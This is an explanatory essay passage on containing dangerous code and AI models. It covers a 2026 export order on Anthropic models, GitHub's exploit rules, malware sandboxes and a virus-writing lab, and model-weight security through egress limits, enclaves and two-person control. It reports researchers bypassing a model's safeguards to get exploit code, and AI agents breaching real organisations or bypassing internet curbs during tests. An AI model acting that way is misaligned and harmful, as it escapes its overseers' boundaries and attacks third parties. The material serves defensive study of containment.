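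The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States. Many people also use a model through their employer's software, where Anthropic may see only the employer's account.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts had made the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 withheld nothing that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran those tests on its own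 product while trying to get it back on sale, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the government based the decision on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed it, because letters of this kind don't require their approval. The government may have had better evidence than Anthropic saw, but outsiders can't judge whether it did.

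It's also unclear whether export law covers this kind of access. The order covered people who only query the models, so it was much broader than a ban on shipping the weights. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity isn't an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. That advice was about computing power in general, and a reply containing a working exploit might be treated differently. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the order reportedly relied on rules about military and intelligence users. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the legal question open.

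On 26 June Commerce let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Four days later Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US institutions that month.

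To reach this outcome, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards. None of these measures sorts users by nationality, which suggests the government wanted stronger safeguards more than a lasting ban on foreigners.

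Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, likewise objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. A letter is faster than a general rule, which can take months to write, and a dangerous model would stay available in the meantime. The government could act by letter and publish its reasons soon afterwards, without the sensitive details.

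The threat of another letter also affects companies that haven't received one. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the scheme. Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved.

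### GitHub's rule on exploits and malware

US export rules generally don't apply to code that its author has published, so the owner of a public website often decides whether an exploit stays online. The largest public site for sharing code is GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

On 2 March 2021, Microsoft released patches for four flaws in its Exchange email server software that attackers were already exploiting. About a week later, the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted code on GitHub showing how to exploit some of them. GitHub removed it within hours, citing its rules and the ongoing attacks.

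Many researchers were angry, partly because GitHub had long hosted exploits for other companies' products. Tavis Ormandy, a Google researcher, objected that GitHub had encouraged people to share such code and then decided for itself what was responsible. Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, defended the removal because tens of thousands of Exchange servers were still unpatched. Hutchins had the better argument about timing, since a delay of a few days would have given administrators time to install the patch. But Microsoft owned both GitHub and Exchange, which made GitHub's motives hard to trust, even if GitHub would have treated a competitor's flaw the same way.

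GitHub proposed new rules that April, invited comments and published the final version in June. The rules explicitly allow people to post exploits and malware for research. They prohibit using the site to support an attack directly, for example by having malware on a victim's machine fetch further files from GitHub. If that happens on a large scale, GitHub may restrict research code too. It usually requires a login to access the files and removes them only as a last resort. The owner can appeal.

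The rule separates publishing an exploit from operating an attack, much as MalShare did when it changed its delivery method but kept its samples online. Under the final wording, it would have been harder for GitHub to remove Jang's code, because although attackers were exploiting Exchange at the time, there was little sign that their malware was fetching his file from GitHub.

GitHub has sometimes removed more than investigators wanted. In March 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor hidden in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. GitHub disabled the project's pages, which kept people from downloading the infected version there but also blocked access to the project's history while researchers were trying to work out what the attacker had changed. They had to use copies elsewhere until GitHub restored the pages the following month. A login requirement and a prominent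 warning would have prevented most accidental downloads and left the evidence available.

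## Running hazardous programs in isolation

Someone who receives a malware sample usually wants to run it, because that is often the quickest way to learn what it does. Before it is run, nobody should be able to start the file by accident, which is fairly easy to arrange. Once it is running, it must not reach anyone else's computer. This is harder to arrange because many malicious programs do very little without an internet connection.

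### Storing live samples

*Building a malware lab in the age of big data* (Svajcer, 2015) dates the first dedicated virus laboratories to the early 1990s, when researchers needed somewhere safe to store their samples. A stored sample can't do anything until it is run, so most precautions aim to stop people from opening it by accident. Staff can rename the file so that the operating system doesn't recognise it as a program, remove its permission to run, and put it in an encrypted container such as a password-protected zip file. The container also stops the archive's own antivirus scanner from deleting the collection.

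A separate machine adds protection, especially if it differs from the samples' usual targets. A virus written for Windows on an ordinary PC won't normally run on a server with a different operating system and type of processor.

Shared facilities also have to keep one user's samples away from everyone else. DETERLab, a network that many research groups use for security experiments, planned to store a 60-gigabyte malware archive that would grow by about a gigabyte a day. Vetted users would reach it through a password-protected folder. During a malware experiment, their home directories and other shared folders would be read-only, so that nobody could save a sample there. The rules also barred users from copying malware out of the experiment and from running it in an experiment meant for something else. The read-only folders help enforce the first rule, but the second depends largely on users'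 care. According to the planning notes, the policy needed more work.

Some people who ask for a live virus don't need one, such as a company that only wants to check that its scanner is switched on. EICAR, a European antivirus research group, offers a harmless test file that scanners treat as a virus. It advises keeping real viruses in a "secure, controlled and independent laboratory environment".

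### Isolation during a run

An analyst normally runs a sample in a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a computer inside a real one. The analyst saves a copy of the clean machine, called a snapshot, then starts the sample and records which files it changes and which addresses it tries to contact. Afterwards the analyst restores the snapshot, which undoes everything the sample did to the virtual machine. The machine is on a separate network with no route to the organisation's other computers.

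Running malware in full isolation is safe but often uninformative. O'Dea's *Trapping worms in a virtual net* explains that malware came to rely on internet services, which complicated testing in a sealed laboratory. An analyst can simulate some of these services. For example, a fake DNS server can answer every lookup with the address of a laboratory machine, where fake web and mail servers accept whatever the sample sends.

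This may be enough for a worm that only needs another machine to infect. It works less well for a bot, a program that hijacks a computer and waits for orders from a command server, because the analyst usually doesn't know what the orders would be. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti point out in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* that relying on the real server makes an experiment hard to repeat. If the server's owner changes the orders or switches the server off, the same sample behaves differently the next time it is run.

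### The GQ malware farm

For six years, researchers in California ran a system that let malware reach the internet under close control (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, *GQ*, 2011). Each infected machine had its own virtual network, so it couldn't contact its neighbours unless the rules allowed it. All traffic to and from the outside had to pass through a central gateway.

When an infected machine opened a connection, the gateway sent the details to a separate containment server. The server looked up the rules for that machine and returned a verdict, which the gateway enforced.

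| Verdict | Effect on the connection |
|---|---|
| Forward | It goes to its destination unchanged |
| Rate-limit | It goes through, but slowly |
| Drop | The gateway blocks it |
| Redirect | It goes to a different destination |
| Reflect | It goes to a server inside the farm, which may accept anything or imitate a real service |
| Rewrite | It passes through the containment server, which alters the contents |

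Rewriting is the most flexible option. If a bot asks its command server for a new program, for example, the containment server can request a different file and tell the bot that the one it wanted doesn't exist. A separate safety filter limited how quickly a machine could open connections, so an error in the rules would do less damage.

An earlier version had the rules built into the gateway's code, so the team had to take the system down to change them. With a separate containment server, the team could give each experiment its own rules and adjust them without disturbing the others.

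The team first blocked all outside contact for each new sample. The gateway redirected its traffic to a server that accepted everything and gave no meaningful reply. The researchers studied what the sample had tried to send, allowed the narrowest set of connections that looked like requests for orders, and ran it again. They might allow web requests only to addresses of one particular form, because a bot can also attack websites through ordinary web requests. They repeated the process until the bot could receive orders but couldn't act on them outside the farm. In one activity report, a machine infected with the Grum spam program made 682 connections to its command server, while the farm intercepted 144,997 attempts to send email.

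Blocking outgoing traffic by default proved useful in 2008, when the team was studying a botnet called Storm. Articles at the time often claimed that Storm's relay machines did nothing malicious themselves. The team still allowed only the command traffic out, and in June its internal server recorded the relays trying to log in to other people's websites and plant malicious code. Rules based on the articles would have let these attacks through.

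But the team found that it couldn't intercept all email. The Waledac spam program stopped working when the farm's mail server didn't greet it the way Google's would. In June 2009 the researchers therefore let it send one test message to a Gmail server, and their machines soon appeared on a blocklist of suspected spam sources. Google had recognised an unusual word in Waledac's own greeting and reported the machines' addresses. The researchers then stopped allowing even test messages. Instead, their mail server fetched the greeting from the real server and repeated it to Waledac.

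Some malware stops running if it detects that it is in a virtual machine. GQ ran these samples on ordinary small computers and then rewrote the disks over the network, which took about six minutes. It could reset its virtual machines automatically, for instance when a spam program had sent no email for 30 minutes. Resetting too early can make a sample look harmless. For example, one of the 66 worms GQ caught in early 2006 took more than seven and a half minutes to infect the next machine.

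Kreibich and colleagues claimed that, with tight containment, they could guarantee that malware wouldn't harm others, even if they couldn't always get it to behave normally. This claim seems too strong, because they had no tool to verify that their rules worked and they assumed that malware couldn't break out of a virtual machine. The guarantee also depends on distinguishing command traffic from attack traffic. The team that ran a system called Botlab stopped analysing new samples partly because even a harmless-looking message to a command server might cause other infected machines to send harmful traffic.

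Writing containment rules for each malware sample takes skilled people a long time. *Safe and Automated Live Malware Experimentation on Public Testbeds* (Alwabel, Shi and colleagues, 2014) proposes automatic containment so that even novices can run live malware on shared facilities. Automation would let many more people contain malware carefully, but novices would be less likely to notice odd connections like those that revealed Storm's attacks.

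### How malware researchers report containment

Most researchers who ran malware between 2006 and 2011 published little about their precautions. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, a 2012 survey by Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, examined 36 papers from that period that relied on running malware. About two-fifths came from leading security conferences. Two reviewers assessed every paper, and a third settled disagreements. They gave papers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

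Twenty-four of the 25 criteria covered whether the data were correct, the methods clear and the experiments realistic. The remaining criterion was whether the researchers had used containment to limit attacks on others. It applied to only 28 papers because some experiments didn't need containment, such as those with malware that the researchers had rebuilt to control its network access.

| Containment in the 28 papers | Share | Approximate number |
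|---|---|---|
| Met the criterion | 21% | 6 |
| Gave too little information to judge | 71% | 20 |
| Did not meet it | 7% | 2 |

Papers from the leading conferences did only slightly better, at 27%. That is three papers out of 11, so the difference may be chance.

Some experiments may have used containment that their papers didn't mention, since authors have limited space and reviewers may never have asked about it. But three-quarters of the 36 papers reported giving malware internet access, so containment mattered in much of this work. Kreibich and Paxson worked on both the survey and GQ, so they had good reason to think containment important. Their involvement makes little difference to the count, which anyone can check because the survey lists the papers. Practice may have improved since 2011.

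Rossow and colleagues also ran 10,670 samples themselves, allowing internet access but redirecting spam and infection attempts to decoy machines. Only 39.7% produced any network traffic. The command servers for some samples had probably shut down, and other samples may do nothing until a user types or clicks. Allowing a sample to reach the internet therefore creates some risk without ensuring that it behaves normally.

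### The University of Calgary's virus-writing course

In May 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course in which final-year students would write viruses. It expected 16 students. *Virus-Writing Course Stirs Controversy* (Fisher, 2003) reports that two associations of antivirus professionals issued a joint statement against the course. The associations said people could learn from the many viruses already in circulation, or write programs that demonstrated an infection but couldn't reproduce.

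Graham Cluley of the antivirus company Sophos said his staff had never needed to write a virus to stop one, according to Times Higher Education's *PC virus course is 'likely to backfire'* (2003). Sophos's chief executive, Jan Hruska, told virus writers not to apply for jobs there, IT World Canada reported.

The university refused to cancel the course. In a statement quoted by OODA Loop, it replied that anyone who claimed to fight viruses but could not write one was "either uninformed or trying to mislead". This didn't really answer Cluley, whose staff had never needed to write a virus but probably could have. The reply supported teaching students in detail how viruses work, but it didn't show that they needed to build one that could spread.

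The course's instructor and the head of the department later published their safeguards in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004). They had based the first draft of their laboratory rules on Canadian guidelines for biological hazards. Before students could enter the laboratory, they spent about a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics, and signed an agreement drawn up by the university's lawyers. Anyone who preferred not to sign could move to another course. IT World Canada reported that breaking the rules meant failing the course.

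The laboratory was a brick-walled room with one door and no outside network connection. The only data cables leaving it carried pictures from two security cameras. People had to enter one at a time with their own cards, so that the lock recorded everyone. Nobody could take a phone, disk or other device past a strip of coloured tape on the floor. The instructor made a point of letting the students see him leave his own phone behind.

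Students worked in pairs, and a machine would not start until both had entered their passwords. They could run their code only in a virtual machine. Every program they wrote that could spread had to contain a mechanism to stop it from working outside the laboratory or after December 2003.

Aycock and Barker had planned to let students bring disks into the laboratory as long as the disks never left, but dropped the idea after outside reviewers objected. Before the laboratory opened, the instructor checked the computers himself because he hadn't set them up, and he took apart two chosen at random. When the course ended, staff wiped the disks, cleared the printer's memory and put the camera pictures in a safe.

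Aycock and Barker reported only a few minor maintenance problems, none related to security. One small class in one term is weak evidence that the rules would prevent an escape, and the report comes from the people in charge. They acknowledged that they hadn't measured how well the non-technical safeguards worked. They also couldn't be sure of quickly reaching the right people at antivirus companies if a virus got out. Nobody watched the cameras, so the footage could help an investigation afterwards but not stop anyone at the time.

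The associations' most useful suggestion was to use programs that can't reproduce, because they are less hazardous and so need less containment. The expiry mechanism reduced the hazard only in part, since a student could make a mistake in writing it, and no laboratory rule could stop a student from writing another virus at home. The course does not seem to have made its graduates unemployable, however. When Calgary later added a course on writing spyware and spam, EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* noted a warmer response, and the head of one filtering company said he would rather hire engineers who had already studied such programs.

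### Primary and secondary containment

Biological laboratories use two layers of containment for microbes. Primary containment protects the people in the room through equipment and technique, such as ventilated cabinets, sealed centrifuge cups, gloves and careful handling. Secondary containment protects everyone outside if a microbe gets into the room, mostly through features of the building such as double doors, inward airflow, filtered exhaust and wastewater treatment. The biosafety level sets how much of each a laboratory needs.

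For code, the virtual machine is roughly the primary layer of containment, and the separate network or locked room is the secondary layer. Calgary had both. GQ's secondary layer was its gateway, which restricted traffic but couldn't be sealed because it had to let some out. The comparison with biological containment is also imperfect because malware or an AI model might search for weaknesses in its container, which a microbe doesn't do.

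Two layers of isolation help much less if they share a weakness. Suppose each fails in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together in one run out of 10,000, but if the same flaw defeats both, the rate is still one in 100. Partly for this reason, Calgary used different operating systems and processors on its student machines and its server, which would have made it hard for an escaped virus to spread from one to the other.

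Someone also has to maintain the outer layer. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock, broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through old, leaking drains at a site shared by a government-funded institute and the vaccine company Merial. The people responsible had discussed replacing the drains for years without agreeing who would pay. Each laboratory could have followed all its own rules and still have depended on those drains to contain the virus.

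### AI models that reached real systems

Several AI tests in 2026 raised similar problems of responsibility for containment. OpenAI ran the test in which its system reached Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI was responsible for maintaining the boundary. In the Meta case, an outside company, Irregular, had misconfigured the test. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

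A developer that hires a contractor to test its model may assume that the contractor has checked the isolation boundary, while the contractor assumes that the model will stay within its instructions. The contract should name one person who must approve the configuration and can stop the test. The developer should still do its own check of the boundary, because the people whose systems a model attacks have no say in how the two companies divide the work.

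Apparently, no one effectively checked the misconfigured tests before they ran. Someone who hadn't built the environment could have tried to reach the outside from it, much as Calgary's instructor looked for ways to misuse his own laboratory. That would probably have caught a simple configuration error. Against an unknown flaw like the one in OpenAI's case, a quick alarm and a second layer of isolation with a different weakness would have helped more. OpenAI noticed the attack only after it had ended, whereas GQ reported on its machines' connections every hour.

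Both companies responded by stopping some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

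A pause prevents further incidents while it lasts and gives engineers time to repair the boundary, but it doesn't show that the repair works. On 20 September another OpenAI agent contacted an outside service during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training of its most capable models, along with any tests and other work that let them use tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Outsiders could more easily trust a decision to resume if someone other than OpenAI had tested the new boundary first.

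## Keeping copies from leaving

A sealed test network limits what a running program can reach but doesn't stop anyone from copying the stored file. A thief has to find a copy, get a readable version, and move it out of the building or across the network. An archive can put an obstacle at each step. Most published designs protect model weights, and some do little for smaller files.

### Fewer copies

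Staff can't guard a copy they have forgotten. RAND called gathering all copies of a company's weights on a few monitored systems a prerequisite for many other controls. As an example of a past mistake, RAND cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. They had meant to share some published models, but their link gave access to a whole storage account, including backups of two employees' computers.

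Copies often accumulate for good reasons. During a long training run, a developer regularly saves checkpoints so that the run can resume after a breakdown. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing security standards don't cover checkpoint storage well enough. The developer can delete most checkpoints once the run has finished. A separate list of controls from RAND recommends regular backups of the weights in secure locations, which is sensible given the cost of training, but each backup is another copy that needs the same protection as the original.

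### Encryption and the custody of keys

Encryption protects a stolen disk only if the thief doesn't have the key. The company therefore has to guard the key as well as the terabytes of weights, and a typical key is only 32 bytes, short enough to write on one line. People sometimes leave keys exposed. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes uploaded to the website GitHub contained an unprotected secret, such as a key or password.

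A company can reduce this risk by keeping its keys in a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and decrypts data itself. Authorized staff can use the device to decrypt data, but they can't read the keys. An intruder who takes over an employee's account can therefore misuse the device only until the company closes the account. A copied key would keep working until the company re-encrypted everything with a new one.

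Experts told RAND that some organisations give a few people in operations or legal departments emergency access to all the encryption keys, which bypasses many other defences. At SL5, a company should have no alternative way to recover a key. It would then lose the weights permanently if every device holding the key failed, so it needs to keep several of these devices in different places.

### Confidential computing

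A processor has to work on decrypted weights, so confidential computing limits where they exist in that form. In a joint paper, Anthropic and the security company Irregular follow the industry in defining it as computation inside a "trusted execution environment", a protected part of the hardware that the rest of the computer can't look into.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes how this should work on an AI chip. The host computer passes encrypted weights to the chip, which decrypts them only after blocking the host from the memory the chip will use. Chips that work together encrypt everything they send one another. The chip encrypts any confidential results before restoring the host's access to that memory. An intruder who controls the host would therefore see only encrypted data.

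The owner of the weights also needs to confirm, through attestation, that the chip is genuine and correctly set up. When the chip starts, it records a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the record with a key stored in its hardware. The owner's key server checks the signature and the fingerprint, and releases the decryption key only if both are right.

Attestation therefore proves that a particular chip loaded particular software, but not that the software is free of flaws. Irregular describes it as a way to confirm that a program won't copy or leak confidential data, but this is true only if someone has examined the approved program thoroughly. Attestation also doesn't stop an authorised user from misusing the model's answers.

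The weights are unencrypted inside the protected environment, which makes the chip a target. Thiergart and colleagues note that vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim their products stop. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, some of the protection also depends on the host's main processor, which the SL5 design assumes an attacker may control. Existing products also can't prevent someone from extracting data by combining operations that are each approved. Thiergart and colleagues require protection against this and give two examples. The chip's built-in software could check that operations run in an approved sequence, or the company could allow only larger, fused blocks of code that it has verified can't leak data, alone or in combination. The second approach doesn't depend on the chip's maker, but it may be more complicated for the company.

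Experts who disagreed about much else told RAND that confidential computing was an important next step, though it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. Support has since remained uneven. The blogger elsiejang1 wrote in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's AI chips did not yet support it. If a company runs the same model on several makers' chips, the model is only as well protected as it is on the least secure of them.

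### Using weights without reading them

Most researchers need to run a model but not copy it, so under RAND's SL3 even authorised staff can use the weights only through software designed to make copying hard. The software should offer a few simple operations and contain as little outside code as possible, because every extra feature may have a flaw. At SL4, specialised hardware handles the external connections.

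Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A narrow interface helps with this dispute because it lets hundreds of people use a model while only a few can copy it. Malware archives can make a similar distinction, as VirusTotal does when it shows free users the scan results but not the file.

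Even with access only through an interface, someone may train an imitation on a model's answers, so RAND also recommends limiting how many queries one account can make. Some research needs direct access to the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, for example, study how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour, and they can't do that from its answers alone.

### Removable media

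Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying out a 2-terabyte drive in a pocket. Small drives are also easy to lose. In 2017 a member of the public found a USB stick in London with unencrypted security files from Heathrow Airport, a case RAND also lists.

An archive can block the ports on its computers, allow only registered drives that encrypt their contents, and search people as they leave. Thiergart and colleagues ban all wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the rooms where staff can reach protected material, and want wireless parts removed from the equipment that stays, or disabled. For SL5, RAND wants rules that would keep even people with approved access from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. These measures protect exploits as well as weights.

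A complete ban on drives is hard to maintain because an isolated network still needs software updates, new data and backups. Allowing a few registered drives under a controlled procedure is safer than a total ban that staff quietly ignore.

### Enclaves in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues put one isolated network inside another. The outer network has no connection to any external network, but it can link several sites, including offices far from the data centre, over encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's device doesn't expose the traffic.

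The weight enclaves are inside this network and contain the computers that train, run or study the protected models. Each enclave occupies a single site and can't connect directly to another. Its computers run only code that the company has tested and signed. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place in confined environments outside the enclave, to keep untested code away from the weights.

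Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. Transfers too large for that limit have to travel on an encrypted drive. If the keys stay in hardware at the two sites, someone who steals the drive in transit can't read it.

This design makes it difficult to train one model at several sites, because computers that train a model together normally exchange updates every few seconds. As a speculative example, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that for some kinds of training the sites might exchange updates once a day on drives, though they acknowledge that this may prove infeasible. A daily delivery of 2 terabytes would carry as much data as a line running constantly at 185 megabits per second, so the delay would probably be a bigger problem than the volume. Thiergart and colleagues also ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance lines could be safe enough against a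 leading state, since this would affect how much data has to travel by drive.

### How long a copy takes

An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave. The minimum time to copy a file out is its size in bits divided by that rate. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a fast office connection, copying it would take at least 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

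| Outgoing limit | 2 terabytes of weights | The same weights compressed to a quarter | 100-kilobyte exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | Under 0.001 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 0.08 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 0.8 seconds |

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, so that it can run on cheaper machines. A thief might do the same and accept a slightly worse model. A company should therefore calculate its limit on outgoing data from the smallest useful version of the model.

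Egress limits work for large model weights but not for small pieces of code. To delay theft of the exploit in the table by a day, an archive would have to slow its connection to about nine bits per second, or roughly one letter of text each second. Encryption keys and short descriptions of a training method are even smaller. To protect all of these, an archive has to restrict who can read them, control drives, and disconnect them from the network.

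Even for weights, a limit on outgoing data has to be low enough that copying them takes longer than noticing the theft. The CIA didn't notice its loss for a year, so a limit of 1 megabit per second would not have stopped the theft of a 2-terabyte file in that time. Stretching the uncompressed copy to a full year would take a limit of about half a megabit per second. That limit applies to the combined outgoing data from every place that holds the weights, which is another reason to keep them in few places.

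RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with ordinary work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Which group is right probably depends on what the model is for. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries some 30,000 tokens of plain text a second, enough for a good deal of internal research. A popular public service that produced a million tokens per second would send out 2 terabytes of text in under six days, so a limit that let it run could not also delay the theft of that much data for months.

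Thiergart and colleagues also state that their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. If they aren't, a company needs different controls. The proposal is mainly concerned with companies that use their best models internally for AI research, where this condition is more likely to be met. They suggest reducing the output further by summarising results inside the enclave, or by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves. They have not yet settled on a figure for the limit.

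### Anthropic's controls since May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company put several of these defences into practice. By the time it released Claude Opus 4 that May, Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls. It restricted where staff could store weights, and access to the weights required a second person's approval and expired automatically. Company computers ran only approved programs. In the most sensitive code repositories, every change needed a cryptographic signature, and some also needed extra reviewers.

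Anthropic considered egress limits the most experimental of these controls and called its first version preliminary. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would have great difficulty taking the weights before someone noticed. This relies more on detection than the SL5 design does, since Thiergart and colleagues want a hard cap that works even if nobody notices the theft. Anthropic reported that setting limits made unusual traffic easier to recognise from the start, because its engineers had to find out what data normally left its systems.

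Anthropic did not intend the controls to stop states that specifically targeted it, or insiders who had or could request access to systems that process weights. These insiders are the employees best placed to take a copy. Requiring a second person's approval makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not claim to be protected against them. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so Anthropic's ASL-3 is not equivalent to it.

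This is also the company's own account. Anthropic said that outside auditors had reviewed the early design, but that the company still had to resolve exceptions to its controls. Its shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, listed egress limits and sophisticated insiders among the areas it would work on next.

Anthropic's original policy on these controls expected governments to help where a single company couldn't defend against states on its own. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, reassessed such assumptions, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*. In April, the company let the trust that helps oversee it request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. These changes may improve scrutiny, but outsiders can't learn from them how low the egress limits now are.

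Anthropic also has more places to protect. According to elsiejang1, in November 2025 it became the first leading AI developer with partnerships at all three major cloud providers, and it trains and runs its models on three families of chips. Anthropic requires equivalent controls from such partners, but each additional provider makes it harder to keep the weights in a few places. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to move them to isolated networks.

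### Isolation and the speed of research

A programmer normally changes a line of code, runs the program and sees the result within seconds. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit this kind of interactive work inside a weight enclave, where every change has to pass testing and signing first. Much other research can continue outside the enclave at close to normal speed, with less capable models carrying out plans that the protected model has drawn up. The delay mainly affects people who need the weights themselves, including interpretability researchers. Many of them work on making models safer, so isolation could slow safety research more than some product development.

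The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring tools that work in ordinary offices may not keep up with the traffic inside a training cluster. Stopping the cluster to contain a suspected breach wastes expensive computing time, even if the alarm is false. If only one company accepts the costs of strict security, it may fall behind its competitors.

The case for isolation is that a company weighing these tradeoffs itself will probably choose too little security, because it bears only part of the harm from a theft. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, makes this argument about sabotage too. If a foreign state hides a flaw in a model for use in wartime, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Competition makes the problem worse, since each company has a reason to wait for the others to spend first.

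As a compromise, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the US government and companies develop the necessary tools now without having to use them all immediately. The government would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, and later build secure data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. This preparation would not by itself slow AI research, and it would give companies a choice they don't have today.

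It still would not settle when to start isolating the weights. Even if companies can reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, as Thiergart and colleagues hope, a state could steal a model during that time, and isolating the weights afterward would not recover the copy. A company would therefore have to decide at least six months before its model became valuable enough for a state to steal, when the evidence of danger would be weaker and the commercial cost just as high.

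## Two-person control and the separation of duties

Even when a company isolates its model weights, some staff must be able to move them. Vetting will miss some thieves, so archives often require more than one person to carry out a sensitive action.

An archive can prevent anyone from acting alone in three ways. It can require two authorised people to be present, as Calgary's virus laboratory did when it made both students in a pair enter their passwords. It can require approval from two people, who may be in different places. Or it can separate duties, so that nobody may request, approve and carry out the same action. Accountants have long worked this way, so the clerk who approves an invoice doesn't also send the payment.

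Requiring two people to be present is the most expensive option, but it lets one person watch what the other does. A remote approver sees only the request, so an engineer with permission to copy weights to a test server could also copy them to a drive without the approver knowing.

Separating duties reduces this risk. For example, a researcher who needs a model's weights on another group of computers might file a request giving the reason, the destination and an end date. A custodian from another team would check the request, and a program that neither of them controls would copy the weights and then cancel the permission. Anthropic has required a second person's approval for access to its weights since 2025.

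Approval software can't easily verify that two accounts belong to two different people. An administrator who can create accounts, or who knows a colleague's password, as many did at the CIA, can request access under one name and approve it under another. Changes to accounts and to the approval software therefore need a second person's approval too.

### The rule for nuclear weapons

The US military developed its two-person rule early in the Cold War because it feared that one disturbed or disloyal officer could set off a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone can reach a weapon, and each must know enough about the task to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. The two officers who launch a Minuteman missile must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also needs a command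 from another crew in a separate underground centre. The president, however, can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

AI companies could benefit from copying the requirement that both people understand the task, because an approver who can't tell a routine backup script from one that sends the weights elsewhere adds little protection.

### Sharing a secret key

A company can also divide the key that decrypts its weights so that no one person can use it alone. Cutting the key in half is a poor way to do this. If two people each hold half of an eight-digit code, either of them has only 10,000 possibilities left to try instead of 100 million. If one of them loses their half, the other may be locked out.

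In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, now called Shamir's secret sharing. It works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and each person's share is its height at a different value of x.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The secret is 7, and a computer picks the slope 4 at random, so the line is f(x) = 7 + 4x. Ann, Ben and Cara receive these shares:

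| Person | x | 7 + 4x | Share (remainder modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| Cara | 3 | 19 | 8 |

Any two of them can recover the secret. Ann and Ben see that the line rises by 4 between x = 1 and x = 2. Going back one step from Ann's share gives 0 − 4 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Ben and Cara also find a slope of 4, and going back two steps from Ben's share gives 4 − 8 = −4, which is again 7.

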